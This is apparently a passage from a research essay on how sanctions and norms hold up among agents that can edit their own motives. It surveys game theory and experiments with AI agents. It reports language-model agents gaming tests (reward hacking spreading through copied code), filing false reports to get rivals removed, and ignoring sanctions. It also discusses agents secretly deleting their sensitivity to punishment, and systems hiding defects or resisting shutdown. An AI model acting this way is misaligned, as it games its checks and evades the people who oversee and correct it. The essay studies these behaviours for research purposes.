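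Individuals in these models inherit their capacity for internalization and can't change it when a norm becomes inconvenient. Suppose each agent could reduce the value w that it places on punishing an offence. If it judged the change by material payoff, it would reduce w to zero, and the group could follow the course shown in the table above. If it judged by its present motives, the option would make less difference. When punishing reduces an agent's payoff by 1, an agent with w above 1 would want to keep its motive, and one with w below 1 wouldn't punish anyway.

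When offences are rare, an agent gives up little by keeping the motive to punish, but one with an intermediate degree of internalization might also agree to delete it for a small payment. If w is 1.2, punishing an offence is worth only 0.2 more to the agent than the 1 unit it gives up. With 1 percent offences, it would see about ten in 1,000 rounds, so by its own values it would lose only 2 units by deleting the motive. Anyone who planned to cheat could offer it slightly more than that. An agent with a w of 50 would require 490.

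Anagnou and Salge propose testing whether sanctions maintain a pattern of behavior by removing the sanctions and seeing whether the pattern disappears. An internalized norm can persist without sanctions, and they still count it as a norm if the group's sanctions maintained it earlier. With self-editing agents, the test would have to run long enough for the agents to reconsider their motives, because a norm that lasts a day without sanctions might not last a month.

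### Language models that would rather reward

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether AI agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents, all running the same language model, played each public goods game, which lasted 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the group with sanctions could then each spend up to 20 more tokens on other members, with each token either adding 1 to a member's payoff or subtracting 3.

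The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment on people by Gürerk and colleagues:

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
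| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama, made by Meta, matched people's contributions while hardly punishing anyone. The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. As a group, the reasoning models contributed less than the others, and o1-mini often justified giving nothing by saying this would maximize its own payoff.

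The models' generosity with rewards doesn't show that they would permanently give up tokens to uphold a norm. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, so agents that reward each other equally lose nothing. An agent that punishes another loses a token it may never get back. The results are also a poor guide to current systems, because the models date from early 2025 or before and two of the reasoning models played only one run each.

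Anagnou and Salge's more recent review of norms among language models cites a 2024 study by Horiguchi and colleagues that reported agents enforcing metanorms. But Anagnou and Salge argue that much of this research can't show what the models care about on their own, because it either tests for human-like psychology or explicitly gives agents something to care about. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't suggest goals to their agents, which makes the preference for rewards more informative. But a punishment can deter only an agent that minds it, and without suggested goals, it's unclear how much these agents minded losing 3 tokens.

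## Punishing agents that can change what hurts them

A punishment deters an agent only if the agent minds it, and an agent that can edit its motives can change what it minds. The groups in the last section fell apart when punishers deleted their anger. They could also fall apart if offenders deleted whatever made punishment unpleasant.

### How much a sanction hurts

Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and serve four years in identical prisons. Prison torments Sensitive, while Insensitive finds it merely difficult and unpleasant. Kolber argues, as Jeremy Bentham did in 1789, that such punishments are identical in name only. Anyone who wants to deter crime efficiently therefore has to consider how people expect to experience the punishment.

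Let g be what an agent expects to gain from an offence, d the chance that others detect it, and f the felt cost of the sanction, meaning how bad the sanction is by the agent's present motives. The agent complies if

g < d × f.

With the payoffs used here, betraying a cooperator gains a selfish agent 2. Suppose others detect 80 percent of betrayals and respond with contempt, which the agent finds as bad as losing 3 units. The expected felt cost is 2.4, so the agent complies. This is what happens if it edits itself to mind contempt less:

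| Felt cost of contempt | Expected felt cost | Net value of betraying instead of cooperating |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

A one-third reduction in how much contempt hurts an agent is enough to make betrayal worthwhile. Others could respond with harsher contempt, but they would need a hundred times as much to deter an agent with 1 percent of its old sensitivity, and no amount would deter an agent with none. The same calculation applies to guilt and pain.

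The agent might not have to make the edit in advance. Suppose it can delete its shame at any time by giving up 0.1 units. It can then betray someone and delete the shame only if others find out. If found out, it now loses 0.1 units instead of 3, so its expected felt loss is 0.08. An inspector who examined this agent before the betrayal would find a normal sense of shame.

As with guilt, this works only for an agent that dislikes the feeling itself, not for one that wants others to think well of it.

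### Taking what an agent needs

Sanctions can also take away an agent's means, such as its money, its tools or its access to partners. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes three kinds of sanctions that overseers could impose on AI agents that collude: lowering their reward or utility score, restricting their capabilities by cutting off tools or shared memory, and limiting their access to other agents. A lower score, like contempt, won't deter an agent that edits itself to stop caring about it. But an agent without its tools can do less, however it feels about losing them.

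Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and turns every unit it gains into one. It gains 2 paperclips by betraying a partner. If others find out, they refuse to cooperate with it for five rounds, so it gets 1 per round instead of 3 and loses 10 paperclips. The threat deters betrayal if the chance of detection is above 20 percent.

Deleting its fear or regret wouldn't get the agent any of those paperclips back. To become immune, it would have to stop wanting paperclips, and by its present motives that would be much worse than the punishment. Omohundro's reason why agents protect their goals is therefore also a reason why they can't easily escape this kind of sanction. (This is an inference from the deterrence condition and Omohundro's argument, not an experimental result.)

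The two kinds of sanctions often go together among people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of a hunting band in which anyone, even the lowest-status member, could sanction Cephu, an accomplished hunter, in everyday dealings until he rejoined the band. It proposes an equivalent for AI agents, in which others would reduce an offender's standing in proportion to a verified breach and restore it once the offender had put things right. The proposal doesn't rely on shame, and it describes as unknown how other agents' disapproval affects an AI agent's later conduct.

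An agent must also have something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through legal entities called A-corps, which could own property, make contracts and be sued. But *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) warns of the "judgment-proof problem", in which liability fails to deter a party that can't pay. An agent that owns 1 unit can't lose 2, so no fine will stop it from betraying a cooperator. A richer agent could avoid fines by moving its property to a friend before it cheats. Its partners could prevent this by holding a deposit, which would have to be more than 2.5 units if they detect 80 percent of betrayals.

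### Agents with little to lose

Some agents have no aims beyond their present task. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most deployed AI systems have no durable preferences about their own future, and that a call to a language model often keeps no memory of earlier calls unless developers add it. If an agent cares only about finishing today's report, a ban that starts tomorrow won't matter to it, though losing a tool it needs for the report would. Sanctions on this agent have to take effect before the task ends, so they work badly against offences that take a long time to detect. It may be easier to sanction the agent's owner, who will still care about what happens after the task is finished.

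An agent that doesn't care about its own survival can still have a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would interfere with something it does care about. If a paperclip maker expects to make 100 more paperclips, shutting it down prevents all 100. But if a copy would take over and make 95 of them, shutdown prevents only 5. An agent's ability to copy itself could therefore weaken the threat of shutdown more than its indifference to survival does.

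Designers could give agents a strong desire to survive so that threats would work better. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* warns that such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority.

An agent could even edit itself to welcome punishment. If being punished feels as good as gaining 3 units, betrayal is worth 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 units more than cooperating, and harsher punishment makes betrayal more attractive. Taking the agent's resources would not deter it, but would eventually leave it unable to do much harm. At 80 percent detection and a fine of 5 units, the agent loses a net 2 units per betrayal on average, so a stock of 10 lasts for about five betrayals.

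A selfish agent would normally refuse to edit itself so that punishment no longer hurts, because it would end up poorer. The edit could still benefit the agent if others punished only to deter. Once they saw that punishment no longer worked, they would stop giving up resources to punish, and the agent could cheat freely. Punishers who simply want cheaters to lose out would be harder to discourage.

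An AI agent in a simulated town came close to welcoming punishment. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) let ten agents running on a Grok model steal, fight, intimidate each other and report crimes. One agent, Anchor, had the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" in its profile, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. Over the ten main runs in which agents could file reports from anywhere, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

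The sanctions were too weak to show whether this apparent immunity was real. An act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore estimate that the expected loss was about 69 points when a signed record proved every valid report, and 34 when proof depended on witnesses. Even an agent that minded every lost point would, on average, have gained by offending. With certain proof, agents would still have had to report more than 38 percent of these crimes to make them unprofitable.

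The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the runs with witness proof and 11 in the runs with certain proof. They may have responded to the better proof or just to their prompts, which told them how likely proof was. Anchor got its motives from its profile and never edited them. Two of the researchers had designed the record-keeping protocol they were testing.

### Whether immunity is worth having

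Becoming immune to punishment can backfire if others can see it. Suppose B moves first, and A is selfish, but contempt would hurt it by an expected 2.4 points if it betrayed B. This deters A, as guilt did earlier, so both cooperate and A gets 3. If A visibly deletes its sensitivity to contempt, B defects and A gets 1.

If A can hide the edit, its payoff is 5. As with selfish agents among trusting reciprocators, A gains on average only if B has less than a 50% chance of seeing A's true motives. A fear of punishment, like guilt, reassures partners if they can see it. *How to Count AIs* similarly argues that A-corps should be able to make enforceable contracts, partly so that they will be useful.

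A powerful agent that doesn't need partners has less reason to stay punishable. Weaker agents might also want some immunity, since nobody can blackmail an agent with a threat it doesn't mind. A weaker agent might do best to keep its fear of sanctions for betrayal and delete its fear of all other sanctions. Its partners would then have to check which sanctions it still feared, and agree with it about what counts as betrayal.

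### When cooperators get punished

Immunity can also help cooperation, because people sometimes punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008) ran a version of Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. A punisher could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The researchers called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

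Students punished free riders in every city, but in some they punished cooperators just as harshly. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in five of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. The correlation between a city's average antisocial punishment and its average contribution was −0.90.

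Low cooperation probably also leads to antisocial punishment, which would explain some of the link between them. In cities where participants later spent more on antisocial punishment, contributions were already lower in the first round with punishment, before anyone had punished anyone. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in societies where people were more accepting of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker.

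Revenge seems to explain some of the antisocial punishment. Students who were punished more in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next, even though they never learned who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in different cities may have felt different amounts of shame when punished for contributing little. If so, sensitivity to punishment varies even among people who can't edit it.

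Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, tested whether selection would favor antisocial punishment. Players in their model can cooperate, defect, or stay out of the game as "loners" for a small fixed payoff. Without punishment, defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors, and cooperators displace loners in a repeating cycle.

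Each player then chooses separately whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners, which makes 24 possible strategies. Earlier models allowed only cooperators to punish and only defectors to be punished. Rand and Nowak compared the two versions across 100,000 random sets of payoffs. Average cooperation was 34 percent without punishment, 87 percent under the old restriction, and 34 percent when players could use all 24 strategies.

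Punishment helps a common type keep out the type that would otherwise replace it. Loners can hold off cooperators by punishing them, just as cooperators can hold off defectors. On average, 40 percent of the population punished cooperators and 41 percent punished defectors. Cooperation did best when the public good was very productive and punishment did little damage.

Some other models give less bleak results. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) also allowed every strategy and found that coordinated punishment can emerge, although antisocial and opportunistic behavior limits how long it lasts.

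The old restriction is especially hard to justify for agents that edit their motives. An agent that can make itself angry at cheats can just as easily make itself angry at cooperators, and punishment can keep almost any norm stable, as described in the last section.

Suppose A has a guilt of 3 and wants to cooperate with B, but onlookers treat cooperators with contempt. If they notice 80 percent of the time and A finds contempt as bad as losing 3, cooperating is worth 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 to A. Betraying B is worth 2, so A betrays. If A deleted its sensitivity to contempt, it would cooperate. But if the onlookers took 3 units of A's resources instead, deleting a feeling wouldn't prevent the loss. Agents can't easily escape sanctions on their resources by editing their motives, whether the sanctions punish betrayal or cooperation.

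### False reports among AI agents

Agents can also get cooperators punished by lying about them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using three simulated environments, each with rules against things like deceptive claims. In one, agents marketed products on social media and competed for votes from simulated users. In another, chatbots competed to give the answers users preferred. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake, where overfishing could wipe out the stock.

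Half the agents in each environment were "good" and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a language model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They created others with prompts, which ranged from instructions to win at all costs to explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds.

The simplest system removed any agent that another agent reported, and a removed agent earned nothing from then on. The fine-tuned bad agents soon used this system against rivals. In the social media and chatbot environments they filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents explicitly reasoned that a report could eliminate a competitor, although nobody had trained them to do this.

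The agents' reports in the fishing environment were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a marketer gains from eliminating any rival, while a fisher gains most from eliminating those who overfish. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishers within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other systems. "Checked" had a small language model verify each report before removing anyone. "Backfire" also removed the reporter if the report failed the check. "RepVote" gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports, and "EscRepVote" added penalties that grew with each false report. The table shows how well each system removed rule breakers but not rule followers when the bad agents were the fine-tuned ones. Removing agents at random would score 1.

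| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots because it punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies. But it was often the best system against agents prompted to abuse reporting, which lied so much that they were quickly removed. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and never scored below 1.77 in any of them.

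In RepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has a reliability of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a score of two thirds, just enough for a single report to trigger a check. Reports from agents with lower scores trigger a check only when combined with other reports. The formula's weakness is that an agent can file one false report for every two valid ones and keep its score at two thirds indefinitely.

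EscRepVote counts the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on. An agent with six valid and three false reports keeps its score of 0.67 under RepVote but drops to 8/27, or about 0.30, under EscRepVote. It would need 36 valid reports in total to get back to 0.67. This loss of influence is a sanction on the agent's means, and it works whether or not the agent is ashamed of lying.

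Training or prompts fixed each agent's disposition, so the experiment doesn't test agents that edit their own motives. The scores measure which agents the system removed, not whether the threat of removal changed any agent's behavior. An agent that stopped caring about its reward would no longer fear removal, but removing it would still protect the others.

Reliability scores are also based on an agent's past behavior, which may not predict what it does after an edit. An agent could report honestly for months, then delete its honesty and start lying about its rivals. With 330 valid reports under EscRepVote, or 165 under RepVote, it could file ten false ones and still have a newcomer's score. Each false report would only trigger a check, so the agent would also have to fool the verifier to get a rival removed.

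## How norms spread and collapse when motives can be copied

An agent that deletes its honesty harms its partners. If others see it prosper and copy the deletion, the whole norm is at risk. Copying can also help a norm, since agents might copy guilt or loyalty from cooperators who prosper. Sandberg and Fabiano (2017), in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, simulated a society where motives spread this way to explore what might happen if people could buy drugs that changed their social preferences.

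### A hundred agents that copy motives

Each of the 100 agents in the simulation has a "social value orientation", a set of weights for how much it cares about its own payoff and its partner's. An individualist cares only about its own payoff, an altruist cares only about its partner's, and a prosocial agent cares equally about both. Weights can also be negative, as with a competitive agent, which wants to do well and its partner to do badly, or a sadomasochistic agent, which wants both to do badly.

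A run lasts 5,000 epochs. In each epoch, every agent plays ten games with random partners, using either randomly generated payoffs or a classic game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents know each other's motives and play a Nash equilibrium. Each agent then compares itself with another and, if the other seems more successful, moves its own motives part of the way toward that agent's:

new weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × the other agent's weights.

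Here r is the imitation rate. If r is 0.1, an agent that imitated the same model for ten epochs would close about 65 percent of the gap between them. A weight also has a 1 percent chance of changing at random, which represents accidents and experiments.

Success here means satisfaction, not material payoff. An agent deciding whom to copy can judge another agent by how satisfied that agent is, or by how satisfied it would itself be with the other's results. Sandberg and Fabiano found no discernible difference between the two methods, although the earlier discussion of present and future wants suggests that the choice should matter a lot. Their explanation is that agents rarely want very different things from those they compare themselves with, partly because copying makes their motives more alike.

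With random games, the population ended up either mostly prosocial or mostly sadomasochistic. Both states last because the agents in them want compatible things. Two prosocial agents can both be pleased with a result that is good for both, and two sadomasochists with one that is bad for both. Two competitive agents can't both come out ahead, so a population of them keeps changing.

The sadomasochists are satisfied but poor, so when the program replaced the poorest 5 percent of agents with ones that had typical human motives, the sadomasochistic state almost always broke up. Replacing more than 5 percent made the prosocial state even more stable. But when the program replaced only about 1 percent, the population became a fluctuating mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents, even if it had started with typical human motives.

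Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic figure for developed countries is below 5 percent, and quite possibly below 1 percent, because few people there die of poverty. That would leave no single stable state, unless people could only make themselves more or less individualistic or prosocial. In that case, the prosocial state was fairly robust even when the program removed very few agents.

### Sudden shifts in the Prisoner's Dilemma

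When the agents played only the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population kept switching between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. Prosocial agents could invade a population of individualists, and individualists could then exploit the prosocial agents.

The payoffs used here may explain why neither side wins permanently. A prosocial agent cares enough about its partner to cooperate even with a defector, so an individualist can get 5 from it every time. In this game, as in the simulations by Salahshour and Couzin, an agent that cares about its own payoff can't become a reciprocator by also giving its partner's payoff a fixed weight. A mixture of prosocial agents and individualists therefore has no members that cooperate with each other but not with defectors.

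Behavior changed much faster than motives did. Many switches in behavior followed a slow drift in the agents' weights, with no abrupt change at the time of the switch. An agent in this dilemma stops exploiting cooperators once it cares about its partner's payoff at least two thirds as much as its own. A small edit to that weight, from 0.66 to 0.67, therefore changes how the agent treats every cooperator it meets.

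Satisfaction was also a poor guide to how well the society was doing. It was sometimes above its starting level in defecting populations. It also sometimes fell as a population became more cooperative, because agents adapted to mutual defection disliked the change even though it made them richer. Sandberg and Fabiano conclude that agents who each try to become more satisfied can leave everyone less satisfied, so editing motives can itself create a social dilemma.

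In a footnote, they report that the Prisoner's Dilemma also breaks up the sadomasochistic state, because agents trying to minimize their joint payoff have trouble coordinating. That result depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used here, defecting lowers the joint payoff from 6 to 5 if the other player cooperates and from 5 to 2 if the other defects, so two sadomasochists would both defect without needing to coordinate.

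### The danger of uniform motives

A uniform population can cooperate very reliably, but Sandberg and Fabiano warn that it has no subgroup able to resist outsiders who defect. If everyone in a uniform population defects, nobody in it can restart cooperation. A high imitation rate makes populations more uniform. A few orientations come to dominate, and the population moves from one to the next in steps.

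They compare these "moral monocultures" to biological ones, where a single disease can wipe out a whole crop. Software agents might be especially prone to this problem because people imitate each other's values slowly and imperfectly, while an agent could set r to 1 and copy another agent's motives exactly.

### An agent that considers its motives alone

The agents in the simulation imitate without looking ahead. Sandberg and Fabiano also analyzed a single agent that works out which motives would serve it best, assuming everyone else's stay the same.

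If the other agents have typical human motives and the games are random, an individualist gains by becoming more prosocial or altruistic, because this leads to joint actions that give it a higher payoff. An altruist does better by its own altruistic standard if it also starts to count its own payoff. A prosocial agent can't do better by changing its motives.

Among agents with random motives, an individualist that repeatedly reconsiders its motives keeps switching between individualism and altruism, because whichever it holds, it does best to switch to the other. A prosocial agent stays as it is. Sandberg and Fabiano suggest this may help explain why people tend to be mildly prosocial.

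They also give a formal test for a worthwhile edit. Let U be the agent's present utility function, o what others do, a\* the best action by U, and a\*′ the action the agent would take after the edit. The edit is rational if

U(a\*′, o) − U(a\*, o) > 0.

No edit can pass this test as written, because a\* is already the best action by the standard of U when o is fixed. An edit can help only if others respond to it, so the test must let o change. In the simulation o does change, because agents see each other's motives and play an equilibrium. The individualist's reason for becoming prosocial is therefore another case of Omohundro's exception, in which an agent edits its goal because others will then treat it differently.

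Sandberg and Fabiano acknowledge that full knowledge of others' motives is unrealistic, and that their agents have no memory or reputations. The model also leaves out groups. People who cooperate closely within a group are often less cooperative toward other groups, so making individuals more prosocial could increase conflict between groups. It's also hard to predict which drugs companies would develop or who would take them. The paper cites research that found people are less willing to enhance traits they consider fundamental, such as kindness and empathy.

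In the commentary *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement While Illustrating Some Basic Divergencies*, Holm (2017) calls the simulation a very important addition to the debate about human enhancement. Holm argues that participants often talk at cross purposes, and that building a mathematical model exposes this by forcing researchers to define their terms. The word "enhancement" is a good example, because agents in the simulation that become sadomasochistic use the same technology in the same way as agents that become kind.

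### How a minority can overturn a norm

The sudden shifts in the simulation resemble what social scientists call tipping. The economist H. Peyton Young has modeled norms as one of several possible equilibria. In *Social Norms* (2007), he writes that the function of a norm is to coordinate people's expectations about which equilibrium they will play. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015) describes norms as self-enforcing, since everyone wants to conform when they expect everyone else to. If enough people visibly stop conforming, others can come to expect nonconformity and stop conforming too.

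Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many people it takes to change an established convention in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

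When confederates made up less than 25 percent of a group, an average of only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent were. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

The researchers had predicted this with a model based on Young's work, in which people choose the name that would have served them best in their last M encounters. With M set to 12, which roughly matches how the participants behaved, the tipping point in a large population is 24.3 percent. It is lower if people have shorter memories, and it stays well below half even if they remember more than 100 encounters. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal figure.

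Nobody gains by using a name that others don't, so choosing a name isn't a social dilemma. Reciprocators don't see the Prisoner's Dilemma as one either. A reciprocator with a guilt of 3 cooperates if it expects more than half of its partners to cooperate. If it can't see their motives and judges by its last 12 partners, it cooperates if most of them cooperated, which is the same rule as a person choosing the more common name.

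Agents that have deleted their guilt then act like the confederates, because they defect whatever others do. If they make up a share C of the population, the total share of agents that defect, x, settles where

x = C + (1 − C) × f(x),

with f(x) the probability that a reciprocator has met enough defectors among its last 12 partners to stop cooperating. Once C passes the tipping point, the only solution left is one where nearly everyone defects. These are the approximate tipping points for a large population, along with the share of unconditional cooperators that could restart cooperation after a collapse:

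| Reciprocators' guilt | Constant defectors that end cooperation | Constant cooperators that restart it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.1 | 0.4% | 73% |
| 3 | 24% | 24% |
| 4.5 | 48% | 8% |

With a guilt of 3, if everyone knew the true numbers, cooperation would last until half the population had deleted its guilt. It ends when only 24 percent have done so, because some reciprocators meet several defectors in a row by chance and stop cooperating. Their defections then make other reciprocators more likely to meet several defections in a row and stop too.

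A guilt just above 2 leaves little room for occasional cheating, but the table shows that it also lets a handful of constant defectors destroy the norm. In a population where everyone cooperates, all the agents could reduce their guilt from 4.5 to 2.1 without any visible change in behavior, and the norm would become over a hundred times easier to overturn.

Norms can also outlast people's motives for following them. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied this in a laboratory by gradually changing participants' preferences, so that participants had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the pressure to conform. In VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, they point out that it's difficult to know at any given time whether a norm reflects what people want.

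### Changing what AI agents expect

Muralidharan and colleagues tested how a sudden change in membership would affect a cooperative norm among AI agents. Twelve agents played the public goods game in groups of four. After 10 or 20 rounds, the researchers replaced four agents with others whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the prevailing one, then ran the game for five more rounds.

The newcomers were a third of the population, more than enough to tip the naming groups, but the norm recovered. When they arrived after round 20, the gap between them and the others almost disappeared within five rounds. When they arrived after round 10, part of the gap remained, which suggests that older norms were harder to disrupt. The norm recovered best when agents could discuss what to do.

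The results probably differed because these newcomers weren't committed. Centola's confederates used the new name every time, while the AI newcomers moved toward the others. In the experiments without newcomers, agents generally adjusted their contributions toward their own expectations. An agent gave about 0.2 units more in the next round for each unit it had fallen short of what it considered acceptable, although GPT-4o-mini hardly responded to this gap. A motive edit could supply that commitment. If the newcomers had deleted their interest in what others expected, discussion would have had little effect on them.

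### When motives change as fast as behavior

Models of changing motives usually assume that behavior settles before motives change, as Alger and Weibull noted, so the earlier tables show the payoffs agents get after everyone has adjusted. An agent that can edit its motives quickly may judge an edit by the payoffs it gets before anyone else has responded.

For example, say A and B play the dilemma repeatedly, and A cooperates as long as B has cooperated in at least half of their last 12 rounds. After a long period of cooperation, B deletes its guilt and starts defecting. B gets 5 in each of the next seven rounds, then 1 per round once A stops cooperating. If B had kept its guilt, it would have gotten 3 per round. Both totals reach 42 after 14 rounds, and from then on the deletion leaves B worse off. But if B checks after ten rounds, it will have 38 instead of 30 and conclude that the deletion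 worked. Any agent looking for someone to copy will conclude the same.

Fast copying can also destroy motives that slow copying would leave in place. One example is a large population with a guilt of 3 and hidden motives, where agents copy whoever has the highest material payoff. If they copy slowly, cooperation ends when 24 percent have deleted their guilt. Everyone then gets a payoff of 1, so agents no longer have a reason to copy the deletion. The other 76 percent still have their guilt, and enough constant cooperators could restart the norm.

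If the share of agents without guilt starts at 1 percent and doubles every round, it reaches 64 percent after six rounds and could reach 100 percent after one more. At 64 percent, the average agent has met only about one defector among its last 12 partners, so the remaining reciprocators still expect others to cooperate. By the time they notice the defection, there may be no guilt left to revive. A reciprocator that judged guilt-free agents by its own motives would see no reason to copy them.

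*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the timing can matter. It studies pairs of players who meet repeatedly and keep adjusting their strategies. A selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. A learner using "fairness-mediated team learning" keeps changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the two players earn similar amounts, and changes that narrow the gap when they don't. Since a learning rule includes what the learner tries to maximize, switching rules is close to editing a motive.

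The main test was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating about 6 percent of the time. When just one player was a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating.

The team learner achieves this by accepting a lower payoff at first. When both players are defecting, their payoffs are equal, so it tries to raise the total by occasionally cooperating, even though this initially reduces its own payoff. By cooperating only under certain conditions, it can reach a strategy that makes cooperation the selfish learner's best response. Its concern for fairness keeps the selfish learner from exploiting it for long.

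The learner needs to care about both the total payoff and fairness. One that cared only about the total ended up cooperating with a defector, while one that cared only about fairness tended to get an equal but low payoff.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread. When they compared the rules after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning took over. After somewhat more steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. From about 60 steps, team learning took over even if it started out rare. This is one argument for slowing edits down, since an agent that reconsidered its motives after 10 steps would choose selfishness, but would choose team learning in the same game if it waited for 100.

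Team learning doesn't always replace selfish learning, which can persist indefinitely in some games where selfish learners already do well on average, even if the players share the gains unfairly. The simulations also cover only pairs, where each player strongly influences the other.

Some evidence suggests that people learn in a similar way. McAvoy and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Cooperating in every round would have earned them the most against any of the programs. Cooperation rose from about 31 to 85 percent against a generous program, but ended at 33 percent against one designed to take an unfair share. This difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer, so they had apparently given up money to avoid an unfair result.

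### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

The agents in these simulations copy a number or a rule directly. AI agents built on language models usually can't copy each other's motives directly, but they can read what others have done. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of agent in a simulation of a shared resource. The rule-based agents adopted the strategies and beliefs of richer peers, while the language-model agents only read about others' results and decided how to respond.

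*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether reading about others' conduct is enough to spread cheating. The study included 17 experiments, six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

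In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. These are results for the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
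| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents seem to have taken the labels as permission to cheat. But the record also showed them how to cheat, which probably explains why many copied even rejected cheats. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents that could each see the code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent.

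A single committed cheater in 256 is far below Centola's 25 percent. One difference is that a new name is useful only if others adopt it, while cheating passes the test even if nobody else does it. The planted cheater may not have caused all of the cheating, since 14 percent of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The spread also depended on the task. On the second problem Vaid gave the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

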